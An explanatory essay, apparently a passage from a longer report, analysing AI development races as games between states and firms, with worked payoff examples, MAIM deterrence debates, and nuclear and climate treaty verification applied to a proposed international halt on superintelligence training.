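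Someone also has to pay to find out where a threshold lies. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer model in which players can buy this information. It makes groups more successful if it is cheap and less successful if it is expensive, and a player gains from buying it only if it costs considerably less than contributing. Groups do better when buyers share what they learn. Random errors in what they share do little harm, but a large campaign of false information can bring cooperation close to collapse. These results give some support to paying for AI safety tests jointly and sharing the results, though the model has not been tested on real people.

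### From poker chips to AI

Nobody has run these experiments on AI developers, so applying them to AI is an inference. A chip would stand for a unit of restraint, its price for the profit a developer gives up, and X for what that developer would lose in a disaster. The range of uncertainty about the threshold is wide, since researchers disagree even about what to measure. But the loss could be enormous, and cooperation can survive a wider range when the loss is larger.

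Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 24 months of progress, and each month is worth $1 billion to a developer. Each month then adds about 4 percentage points to the risk of disaster, so the developer should stop at once if a disaster would cost it more than $24 billion. Several AI companies are worth far more than that, so the model doesn't imply that self-interested developers must fail to cooperate. However, a company can lose no more than it is worth, no matter how many people the disaster harms.

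The students could gain nothing by being first. If continuing also gives a developer an advantage over its rivals, worth *w* per unit, the line falls to X / (cB − b + *w*). In the chip game, a *w* of €1 would lower it from 15.8 to 7.7, and even a range of 145 to 155 would then be too wide. Knowing exactly where the threshold lies would still deter a developer that would lose its advantage in the disaster, but it might not deter one that expected to keep it.

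The students were also equal, and what counted was the group's total, so careful players could make up for a careless one by buying more chips. With AI, restraint by others cannot make up for one developer that crosses the threshold. How much uncertainty a developer can tolerate before it stops holding back depends on what it stands to gain and lose, and the developer that tolerates the least decides the outcome. That may well be a developer that is behind. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two unequal countries and find conditions in which the leader prefers to pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A known threshold could still hold everyone back, but only if even the least worried developer would lose more than it gained by crossing.

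The number of players matters less in theory than one might expect, because it does not appear in the formula. In practice, a larger group is more likely to include someone who contributes too little, as with the unilateralist's curse. In the two 2012 versions with a fixed threshold, two of the 200 students bought far less than they had pledged, and each caused a group to miss the threshold. Cooperation is therefore easier while there are only a handful of leading AI developers.

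Secrecy does the most harm when the threshold is uncertain. In both of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, students saw one another's pledges before buying chips but did not see the purchases until afterwards. Pledges were enough when everyone knew the threshold, because nobody stood to gain by breaking them. When students knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, most broke their pledges. AI developers who were unsure where the danger began would therefore need some way to check on each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a compatible result in a model of two AI firms. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for the two to keep to a slower pace.

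Seeing rivals take risks can also make people more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people raced each other, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment tests the effect of rivalry and not of a shared danger.

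The experiments also made agreement about the threshold easier than it would be in reality, by giving everyone the same range. A developer that believes the threshold is far beyond other people's estimates sees no danger in its next step, however precise those estimates are. A warning about AI would have to convince every developer able to cross the threshold, including those with the most to gain from doubting it. Doubt about the damage could also matter more for developers than it did for the students, who knew that they would lose at least €10, because some developers may expect hardly any loss.

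Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries stop relying on fear of the threshold and create penalties of their own. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts its members' trade with non-members in the substances it controls. Once enough countries have joined, the rest do better by joining too, which again makes cooperation a coordination game.

A penalty can add to the fear of disaster as a reason to cooperate. When the threshold is between 140 and 160, skipping an expensive chip saves a player €0.95 and costs €0.75 in expected losses, so a fine of just over €0.20 per missing chip would keep the player buying. With a range of 100 to 200, the fine would have to be more than €0.80. Governments could attach a similar penalty to an agreed limit on AI, because a fine can start at an exact number even if the danger does not. The penalty could be smaller if they knew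 more precisely where the danger began.

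## Why each side keeps going: climate, arms and AI races as games

A fine works on people who refuse to cooperate only to save money. That was true of the students with their poker chips, and is roughly true of a country that leaves emission cuts to others. A state in an arms race also fears being weaker than its rival. AI developers may share that fear, and some also hope for a prize big enough to end the contest.

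### Free-riding, fear and the prize

One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what each side would do if it were certain that the other had stopped.

A free-rider would keep polluting even if its neighbours stopped. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage around the world, 2% of it in one country, and avoiding the tonne costs $50. The world gains $150 if the country avoids it, but the country itself spends $50 to save $4. Those figures are the same whether or not its neighbours cut their emissions, so their promises don't change its decision. The country isn't afraid of its neighbours, and it gains nothing by polluting more than they do.

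In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the "security dilemma", in which weapons that one state buys for its own defence alarm its neighbours, who then arm too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that Jervis treated this sometimes as a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes as a coordination game, because a state that arms out of fear may prefer restraint if it expects restraint from others. The paper uses the drone war between Russia and Ukraine to show how fast rivals respond to each other. By one account, about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of range. Drone makers on both sides are therefore experimenting with drones that recognise targets by themselves.

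A developer that hopes for a prize might see its rival's halt as a chance to win. Hatz reports that scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy. One model in Hatz's review, by Stafford and colleagues, combines the fear in an arms race with features of a patent race, where the first to finish gains most and nobody knows how far away the finish is. In that model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, and the danger is especially high when rivals are closely matched.

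### Why repeated rounds help

*Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay published in July 2025, argues that most global coordination problems get easier with time. Fishing fleets that take too many fish do well at first. But everyone can see the stock shrinking, and fleets that keep to their quotas can punish those that don't. Eventually overfishing earns so little that each fleet would rather cooperate if the others do. According to the essay, climate talks should improve in a similar way as the damage becomes visible and countries keep meeting.

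*The Tragedy of Productivity* gives an exact condition for when repetition is enough. Suppose countries cooperate until they catch somebody cheating, then stop cooperating for good, and never accuse anyone falsely. Cooperation lasts if, for each country:

gain from cheating once ≤ chance of getting caught × expected number of later rounds × loss in each later round

In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, a country that cheats on a cooperator gets 4 instead of 3, but once cooperation collapses it gets 2 instead of 3. It gains 1 once and then loses 1 in each later round. If the others always catch a cheat, expecting one more round is enough to cancel the gain. If they catch a cheat one time in four, each country must expect at least four more rounds. United Nations climate conferences have met almost every year since 1995, so climate negotiators can expect many more rounds.

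An AI race may have one decisive round. If the first developer to build superintelligence can prevent anyone else from catching up, no later rounds are expected in which cheating could be punished, so even the certainty of being found out afterwards deters nobody. The essay adds that AI, unlike a fishery, isn't depleted by use, and that rivals can't easily tell how far ahead or how careful the others are. It concludes that the prisoner's dilemma could be permanent for AI.

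Visible climate damage does little to change a free-rider's incentives. If a country bears 2% of the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, and the damage per tonne rises from $200 to $1,000, the country's saving from cutting a tonne rises from $4 to $20. That is still less than the $50 it has to spend on the cut. By the time the damage is plain, the carbon dioxide that caused it is also already in the air. Cheaper alternatives can do more, because if the cost of the cut fell to $3, the country would make it without any agreement. The cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2020.

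Treating the AI race as a single round is also an assumption, which the essay acknowledges by tying it to the most pessimistic models of the race. So far the race has had many rounds, with companies releasing new models every few months, and no company has yet made its lead permanent. The argument applies only if some future lead, unlike those so far, becomes permanent.

The essay also allows for a way out of the race. It ranks outcomes from 1 to 4, and each developer gives a 4 to racing while the other holds back. But winning is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it builds, and rushing makes that less likely. If developers came to believe this, they would value racing alone less, and the game could become a coordination game. Rankings can't show how likely a disaster has to be before that happens, so it helps to give the outcomes numerical payoffs.

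### A race worked through

Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to stop or race. If both stop, each gets 5. A race pays the winner 10 and the loser 0, and two racers have equal chances. Any race, whether one or both take part, has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe that costs each of them 20 and leaves no prize. The payoffs for A are:

A races and B stops: 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*

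both race: 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 5 − 25*p*

A stops and B races: −20*p*

If B races, A does better by racing too, because the catastrophe threatens A either way and racing gives it a chance at the prize. If B stops, A does better by racing only when 10 − 30*p* is more than 5, or when *p* is below one sixth (about 17%). The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. When *p* is higher, each side prefers to stop if the other does, so it is a coordination game.

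Even then, A has to be fairly sure of B. If *q* is the probability that B stops, A should stop when:

*q* > (1 − *p*) / 5*p*

| Chance of catastrophe | A's payoff if only A races | A's payoff if both race | How sure A must be that B will stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 3.75 | Certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 7 | 2.5 | Certainty is not enough |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| 30% | 1 | −2.5 | 47% |
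| 50% | −5 | −7.5 | 20% |

Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about whether a halt is possible, because one thinks *p* is 5% and the other thinks it is 30%.

The developers can disagree in the same way. Suppose A puts the risk at 5% and B puts it at 30%. A will race whatever B does. B knows this and expects −2.5 from racing and −6 from stopping, so B also races, even though B estimates that each would do better on average if both stopped. Both also race if each privately puts the risk at 30% but thinks the other puts it at 5%. Evidence of danger has to persuade both developers, and each has to know that the other is persuaded.

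If the payoff from catastrophe were −90 instead of −20, the line would fall from 17% to 5%. A clear lead also changes the game. If A has an 80% chance of winning when both race, A expects 8 − 28*p* from racing, which is more than 5 whenever *p* is below about 11%. In that range, A would turn down even a perfectly enforced agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* replies that nobody knows in advance who will win, that rivals may copy or steal the winner's lead, and that a catastrophe would not spare the winner. The first two points give the leader reason to doubt the 80% or the value of the prize. The formula already includes the third, which persuades only a leader who thinks *p* is high.

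Roussel and colleagues put the risk in a race at 15%, based partly on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of those researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extreme disaster. A risk of 10% or more could fall on either side of the threshold in the worked game, and 15% falls just below it. The game's payoffs are invented, so the closeness of 15% to the threshold means nothing in itself, but it shows that we can't tell from a survey like this which game developers are playing.

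Their own model keeps the risk at 15% and varies how bad the catastrophe is. For two evenly matched states with the whole prize at stake, and with uncertainty at the lower of the two levels they plot, their formulas imply that both race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 9 times, the states face a coordination game. Above that, each state pauses even if the other races. This never happens in the worked game, where stopping has no effect on the rival's race. In their model, a state that "pauses" keeps developing AI slowly and with full safety, so it still has about an 18% chance of finishing first and avoiding the catastrophe. Whether that is realistic depends on how much speed a careful developer gives up.

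### How hard trust would be to build

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that states are in a "trust dilemma", another name for a coordination game. They address advocates of a US race for superintelligence and accept two of the advocates' assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this.

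On those assumptions, Katzke and Futerman see three dangers. A rival that expects permanent defeat has reason to attack before the project is finished. An advance fast enough to outmatch every army would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. If the winner does control it, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's courts and legislature as easily as a foreign state.

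They illustrate the result with a simple game. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back too. They therefore say that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

The threshold is low because of the payoffs, which the three dangers have to justify. Combining the dangers does help Katzke and Futerman's case. In the worked game, three independent risks of 6% each would make *p* about 17%, just enough to cross the threshold. But a leader who expects to hold the new power may not count its concentration as a danger. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely loss of control is, so someone who accepts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and thinks all three risks are small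 can still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

In their own example, a rational state races despite the danger. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous, so it races. If it came to believe that the chance of China building one was only 5%, it would do better to hold back.

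Ali Dasdan published *The Tragedy of Productivity* in December 2025, then corrected and extended it in November 2026. The paper now disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about what kind of game this is less than its title suggests. It proves that if each side does better by racing whatever the others do, the only stable outcome is that everyone races, and that this is a tragedy if all of them would prefer joint restraint. It argues that AI plausibly meets both conditions but doesn't derive them. It cites Katzke and Futerman's view and a RAND model in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma for only some values of the inputs and a coordination game for others.

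The paper is more pessimistic about whether rivals could build the trust they need. On most of its eight dimensions, it judges the conditions for controlling AI less favourable than those for past arms control. For example, leading in AI brings prestige, while using chemical weapons brings disgrace. Armies that gave up poison gas could use conventional weapons instead, but the paper sees no close substitute for AI. Past arms control also came slowly and only after the weapons had been used, which might be too late with superintelligence. Armies first used gas on a large scale in 1915, but the treaty banning its possession dates from 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima.

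The comparison is persuasive about AI in general, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI is unlikely to succeed. They want to restrict only projects to build superintelligence, which they expect can be distinguished from ordinary commercial AI. That looks optimistic, because frontier companies sell the public the same models they use to speed up AI research. A limit on the largest projects would therefore also restrict commercial products.

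The paper also gives each problem a "Tragedy Index". The author uses their own judgement to grade five features of the problem from 1 to 4, then raises ten to the power of the average grade. AI scores 3,981, while climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs each score 1,000. One of the five features is how much everyone loses if cooperation fails. A bigger loss raises the score, but the author acknowledges that it can also make cooperation easier, just as a worse catastrophe turned the worked game into a coordination game. Without that feature, AI still ranks first, followed by bank runs. A high score doesn't mean that a problem is hopeless, since governments largely solved bank runs by insuring deposits.

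### Deterrence by retaliation

Rivals can also hold back without trusting each other. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after being attacked, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. It depends on a "second strike", meaning that enough weapons survive a surprise attack to make the attacker regret it. States usually rely on submarines for this, since an enemy would have to find nearly all of them at once. A state with a secure second strike can wait for proof that an attack is real, because it will still be able to respond.

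Deterrence of this kind discouraged the two sides from using their weapons, but not from building tens of thousands of them. That makes such deterrence a poor model for superintelligence if the danger lies in building it.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* lists second-strike capability among the stabilisers missing from an AI race, since a state that loses the race has no comparable way to hit back. But the loser would still have its nuclear weapons unless the winner's AI could disable them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects arguments on both sides of this debate. One is that even an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would struggle to disable the weapons, because states can keep the computers that control their missiles off every network, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might leave dozens of warheads. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West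 Point discusses whether AI might find submarines from their wakes or from tiny changes in water temperature, and predicts that AI will also help submarines hide, for example by running underwater drones that imitate them.

If nuclear arsenals survive, winning the race is worth less. In the worked game, cutting the prize from 10 to 7 lowers the threshold between the two games from 17% to about 7%. People who think superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence therefore have more reason to expect a race than people who think it would not.

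### Threatening to disable AI projects

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed moving the threat to an earlier stage. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, states would watch one another's AI projects and threaten to disable any that seemed about to give its owner total dominance. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that they expect states to attack such projects anyway, and that they think agreed warnings and gradual escalation would make this less dangerous. They most want to deter AI research that AI carries out by itself, because it could produce either an unbeatable lead or an AI that nobody controls.

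The threat works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters, but some senior American officials refused to believe it. According to the Modern War Institute essay, superintelligence is unlikely to leave any such trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the biggest data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to spy on them. They add that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

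A satellite can find a data center, but it can't show whether the computers inside are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Finding that out takes spies or stolen data. Delaney therefore concludes that someone who wants Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to work should not want AI companies to have the strongest possible security. But weak security also makes model weights easier to steal.

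States also need enough time to act on what they see. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, sets out conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM as proposed does not meet them. Abecassis thinks fully automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if those projections turned out to be wrong.

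Even with months to spare, a state has to decide when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line for nuclear deterrence. AI takes over research gradually, and the leading state could go a little further each month without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

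But the automation of research is much harder to notice than a power grid failure. Even METR's estimate, made with access to Anthropic's internal data, rested partly on ambiguous evidence. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge the extent of automation from outside, and then decide whether to risk a war over it.

The lack of a second strike makes the decision harder. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM shouldn't be judged as retaliation because it relies on pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. This answers the complaint that MAIM needs a second strike, but it also means that a state that waits for better evidence may lose its only chance to act. A state with missile submarines can wait and still retaliate. The comparison with Iran is also imperfect, because Iran had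 no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that loses its project to an attack is no worse off than if it had given the project up. The same holds in the worked game. At *p* = 10%, racing alone is worth 7 and stopping together is worth 5. If sabotage succeeds half the time and leaves the racer with the same 5, racing is worth 6 on average, which is still better than stopping. Even if sabotage succeeded nine times in ten, racing would be worth 5.2. The threat deters only if failure leaves the racer worse off than stopping. If a racer whose project fails also loses the 3 it put in, racing with a one-in-two chance of sabotage is worth 4.5, and stopping is better.

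Hendrycks and Khoja do expect extra costs, since a racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. They argue that even if MAIM failed to deter a racer, sabotage would usefully slow its project. MAIM might also reassure a state that wants to stop. At *p* = 20%, a developer that stops while its rival races expects −4. If it could disable the rival's project half the time and restore the payoff of 5, it would expect 0.5. None of these sums includes the chance that sabotage starts a war.

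That chance depends on how far the attacks go. Delaney lists possible steps, from cyberattacks and cutting cables to killing researchers, firing missiles at data centres and using nuclear weapons. China would probably begin with the mildest steps, which would leave time to negotiate. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that it will then attack American AI projects, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The product of these, about 25%, is Delaney's estimate of the chance that this process slows AI by at least six months.

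Delaney's definitions suggest that the delay itself is more likely than 25%. Delaney counts China as attacking only if the attacks set American AI back by six months or more, so the first two steps alone make such a delay 42% likely. The 25% is better read as the chance that the attacks cause this delay and the United States then backs down. The remaining 17% covers cases where the attacks do serious damage but the United States refuses to back down, which could start a war. Even if the United States did back down, Delaney expects each side to be tempted to restart in secret unless it could confirm that the other had stopped.

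## Checking that others have stopped: treaties and inspection

Two states that agree to stop their AI projects will each want proof that the other hasn't restarted in secret. Verification means checking, by inspection or measurement, that a party is keeping an agreement. It is easiest when inspectors can count the thing the agreement restricts and when a breach produces a signal that outsiders can detect. The more a state would gain by cheating unnoticed, the better detection needs to be.

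Let *d* be the chance that the others notice a breach in time to respond. If they miss it, the cheat gains *G*, and if they notice it, the cheat loses *P*. Cheating doesn't pay on average when *d* × *P* is at least as large as (1 − *d*) × *G*, which gives:

*d* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *P*)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain rises to 36 and the penalty stays the same, the chance has to be 90%. A country that secretly burns extra coal gets only some cheap energy, so climate inspectors could miss many violations and still deter cheating. A state that secretly built the first superintelligence might gain so much that inspectors would have to catch almost every attempt.

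### What inspectors can count

| | Can inspectors count it? | Can outsiders detect it? | What a secret breach gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, by weight, with some error | Often, from tiny traces | A bomb |
| Bomb tests | Yes | Easily in the air, less reliably underground | A better bomb |
| Carbon emissions | Yes, from fuel records | Roughly, from air samples and satellites | Cheaper energy |
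| AI chips | Yes, one by one | Large sites only | Depends on the number of chips |
| Training runs | Yes, in operations, with access to the chips | Only the power use, not the purpose | Possibly a decisive lead |
| Copied weights | No | No | Use of the model |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, assumes that 8 kg of plutonium may be enough for a bomb. Plants dissolve plutonium and pump it through pipes, so nobody can measure it exactly. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and the measurement error is 1%, 80 kg could go missing unnoticed, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and chemical analysis. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that bomb materials have measurable signatures, so a routine inspection can expose secret work from tiny traces. In 1992, samples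 from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers, but serial numbers don't help inspectors find hidden chips. The best clues from outside a site are the building's size and electricity use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that a site with 100,000 H100s, a leading NVIDIA chip of 2023, is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

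Whether that is good enough depends on how many chips a secret training run needs. By their figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so finishing in 90 days would take only about 130 chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of recent leading models, would take about 13,000 chips over the same 90 days, and spies would probably find that many.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a stock that a state hides now will stay dangerous for many generations, whereas a chip typically works for only a few years. But better algorithms make each hidden chip more useful during those years, while no discovery is likely to let a state make a bomb from a tenth of the plutonium it needs today.

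Governments estimate their carbon emissions mostly from how much fuel people burn, and these figures can be badly wrong. In 2015 new Chinese statistics showed that the country had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than it had reported. Such an error would be alarming in an arms treaty, but burning extra coal doesn't give a country power over its rivals.

Inspectors have no good way to check for copies of a model's weights. A large model fits on a single hard drive, and a state that had deleted a thousand copies could not prove that it hadn't kept one. Inspectors enforcing a treaty might therefore be able to verify that states have stopped developing models, but not that they have deleted every copy of a model that has already spread.

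### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946, a group of American advisers, among them Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would not stop countries from making bombs. If each country ran its own uranium mines and plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to guess its intentions. The advisers proposed that an international authority should own all the dangerous facilities. Anyone else caught enriching uranium would then be in breach, whatever reason they gave.

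Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no country could veto, and said the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterward. At the end of the year, ten countries on a UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council ended the plan's chances, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

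The plan was well designed for verification because it required checking ownership rather than intentions. It failed largely because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs. A halt to AI development could raise the same difficulty if it required China to admit inspectors while American companies kept most of the chips.

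### The test ban of 1963

By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley explains in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

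Suppose there are 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors visit three or seven of them at random. If one of the 50 is a secret test, three inspections have a 6% chance of finding it and seven have a 14% chance. But a state developing a new weapon usually needs a series of tests. If five of the tremors are tests, the chance of catching at least one is 28% with three inspections and 55% with seven. By the formula above, three inspections would deter the series only if the penalty for getting caught were at least 2.6 times the gain from the tests. With seven, a penalty slightly smaller than the gain would be enough.

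The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from afar, but did not ban underground tests. It greatly reduced fallout, but they carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Detection has since improved so much that in 2006 a worldwide network picked up a North Korean test of less than one kiloton. A treaty banning all tests has been open for signature since 1996 but is still not in force.

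The AI equivalent would be to ban only the training runs that others could detect. That would still allow smaller runs, and a developer with good enough algorithms might not need larger ones.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to admit inspectors. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Scher and colleagues count 191 members and more than 700 facilities under IAEA inspection. The agency has over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals at these sites.

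The inspectors' worst failure was in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been working secretly on a bomb, partly in buildings at a site they had regularly visited. They had been checking only the material that Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger model agreement, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept it.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Afina and Lewis nevertheless call the International Atomic Energy Agency's record extraordinarily successful, and in 2023 they credited it with helping to hold back Iran up to then. In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites. Inspectors can warn other governments, which must then decide how to respond.

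### Montreal and Paris

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts substances that damage the ozone layer, including CFCs, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It bans members from trading these substances with non-members, so a country that refused to join would have lost both suppliers and customers. A fund helps poorer members pay for substitutes. Every country in the United Nations has joined.

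The protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan later showed that roughly half of the rise came from eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers and emissions fell. Scientists detected the breach without entering a Chinese factory, but only after several years. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but an AI race might be over if a breach of a shutdown went unnoticed for that long.

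Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country chooses its own target and has to report its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the target or for leaving. Nearly every country could accept these terms because they required so little. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rule if its members controlled something that outsiders needed, and advanced chips are the obvious candidate. The rule would weaken as China's own chip industry grew, unless China was a member. CFCs were also easier to give up than AI would be, because they had substitutes and were a small part of the economy.

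### A draft treaty for halting AI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing AI. They want the treaty to cover every country because they think that if only America paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

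At first, only the United States and China would sit on a governing council, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every treaty member would have to find all its clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and put them in declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Members would hand over a list of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. They would need permission to move chips and could destroy them only under supervision.

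Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

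The rules for using the chips depend on the size of the training run:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for training operations, and training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 38 times as many operations as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

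Inspectors could check how the chips are used by watching them with cameras, measuring their power and heat, and rerunning a sample of the declared work. They could also connect the chips with slow cables. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so these chips could serve customers but not train large models. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

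The draft also bans research into more efficient training and better chips. Scher and colleagues admit that such a ban is normally a bad idea, but argue that the limits on chips would fail without it. A cluster of 16 chips, small enough to escape monitoring, takes two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years the same cluster could match today's result in 81 days. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about 20 days.

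Research is much harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues propose that officials interview researchers, track where they work and reward whistleblowers. They think this may be feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also cite a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work after the Cold War.

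If a country broke the treaty, the others would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then disrupt its AI projects, much as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Members would not sell chips to countries that never joined, and could take the same measures against them if they worked towards superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they saw no political will for it. Their design concentrates on stopping new training, which is easier to verify than what existing models are doing. They could accept that focus because it was not obvious in August 2025 that running existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. METR later estimated that AI was responsible for most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress, which considerably weakens that assumption.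 A treaty signed now would probably also have to provide for monitoring how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expected to require more invasive controls.

### Inspectors inside the companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, code and records of how the companies use their chips. Choussat and Khoja think giving inspectors access would be simple because most AI companies already log employees' screens and keystrokes. They disagree with people who think a slowdown must wait for better technology, such as chips that can prove what they have computed without revealing any secrets.

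Inspectors in this position could enforce more detailed rules than a limit on operations. Choussat and Khoja suggest limiting how long AI agents may work unsupervised, or checking whether the largest jobs on a company's chips are research into more capable AI. Lifland and colleagues propose that American companies use at least, for example, 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can examine. Auditors with extensive access would check these shares.

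The obvious objection is that each country would see the other's secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies guard their secrets so poorly that determined states can steal most of them anyway. That may be true, but companies clearly still think they have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic, for example, would presumably be reluctant to show Chinese officials the evidence it cut from METR's published report.

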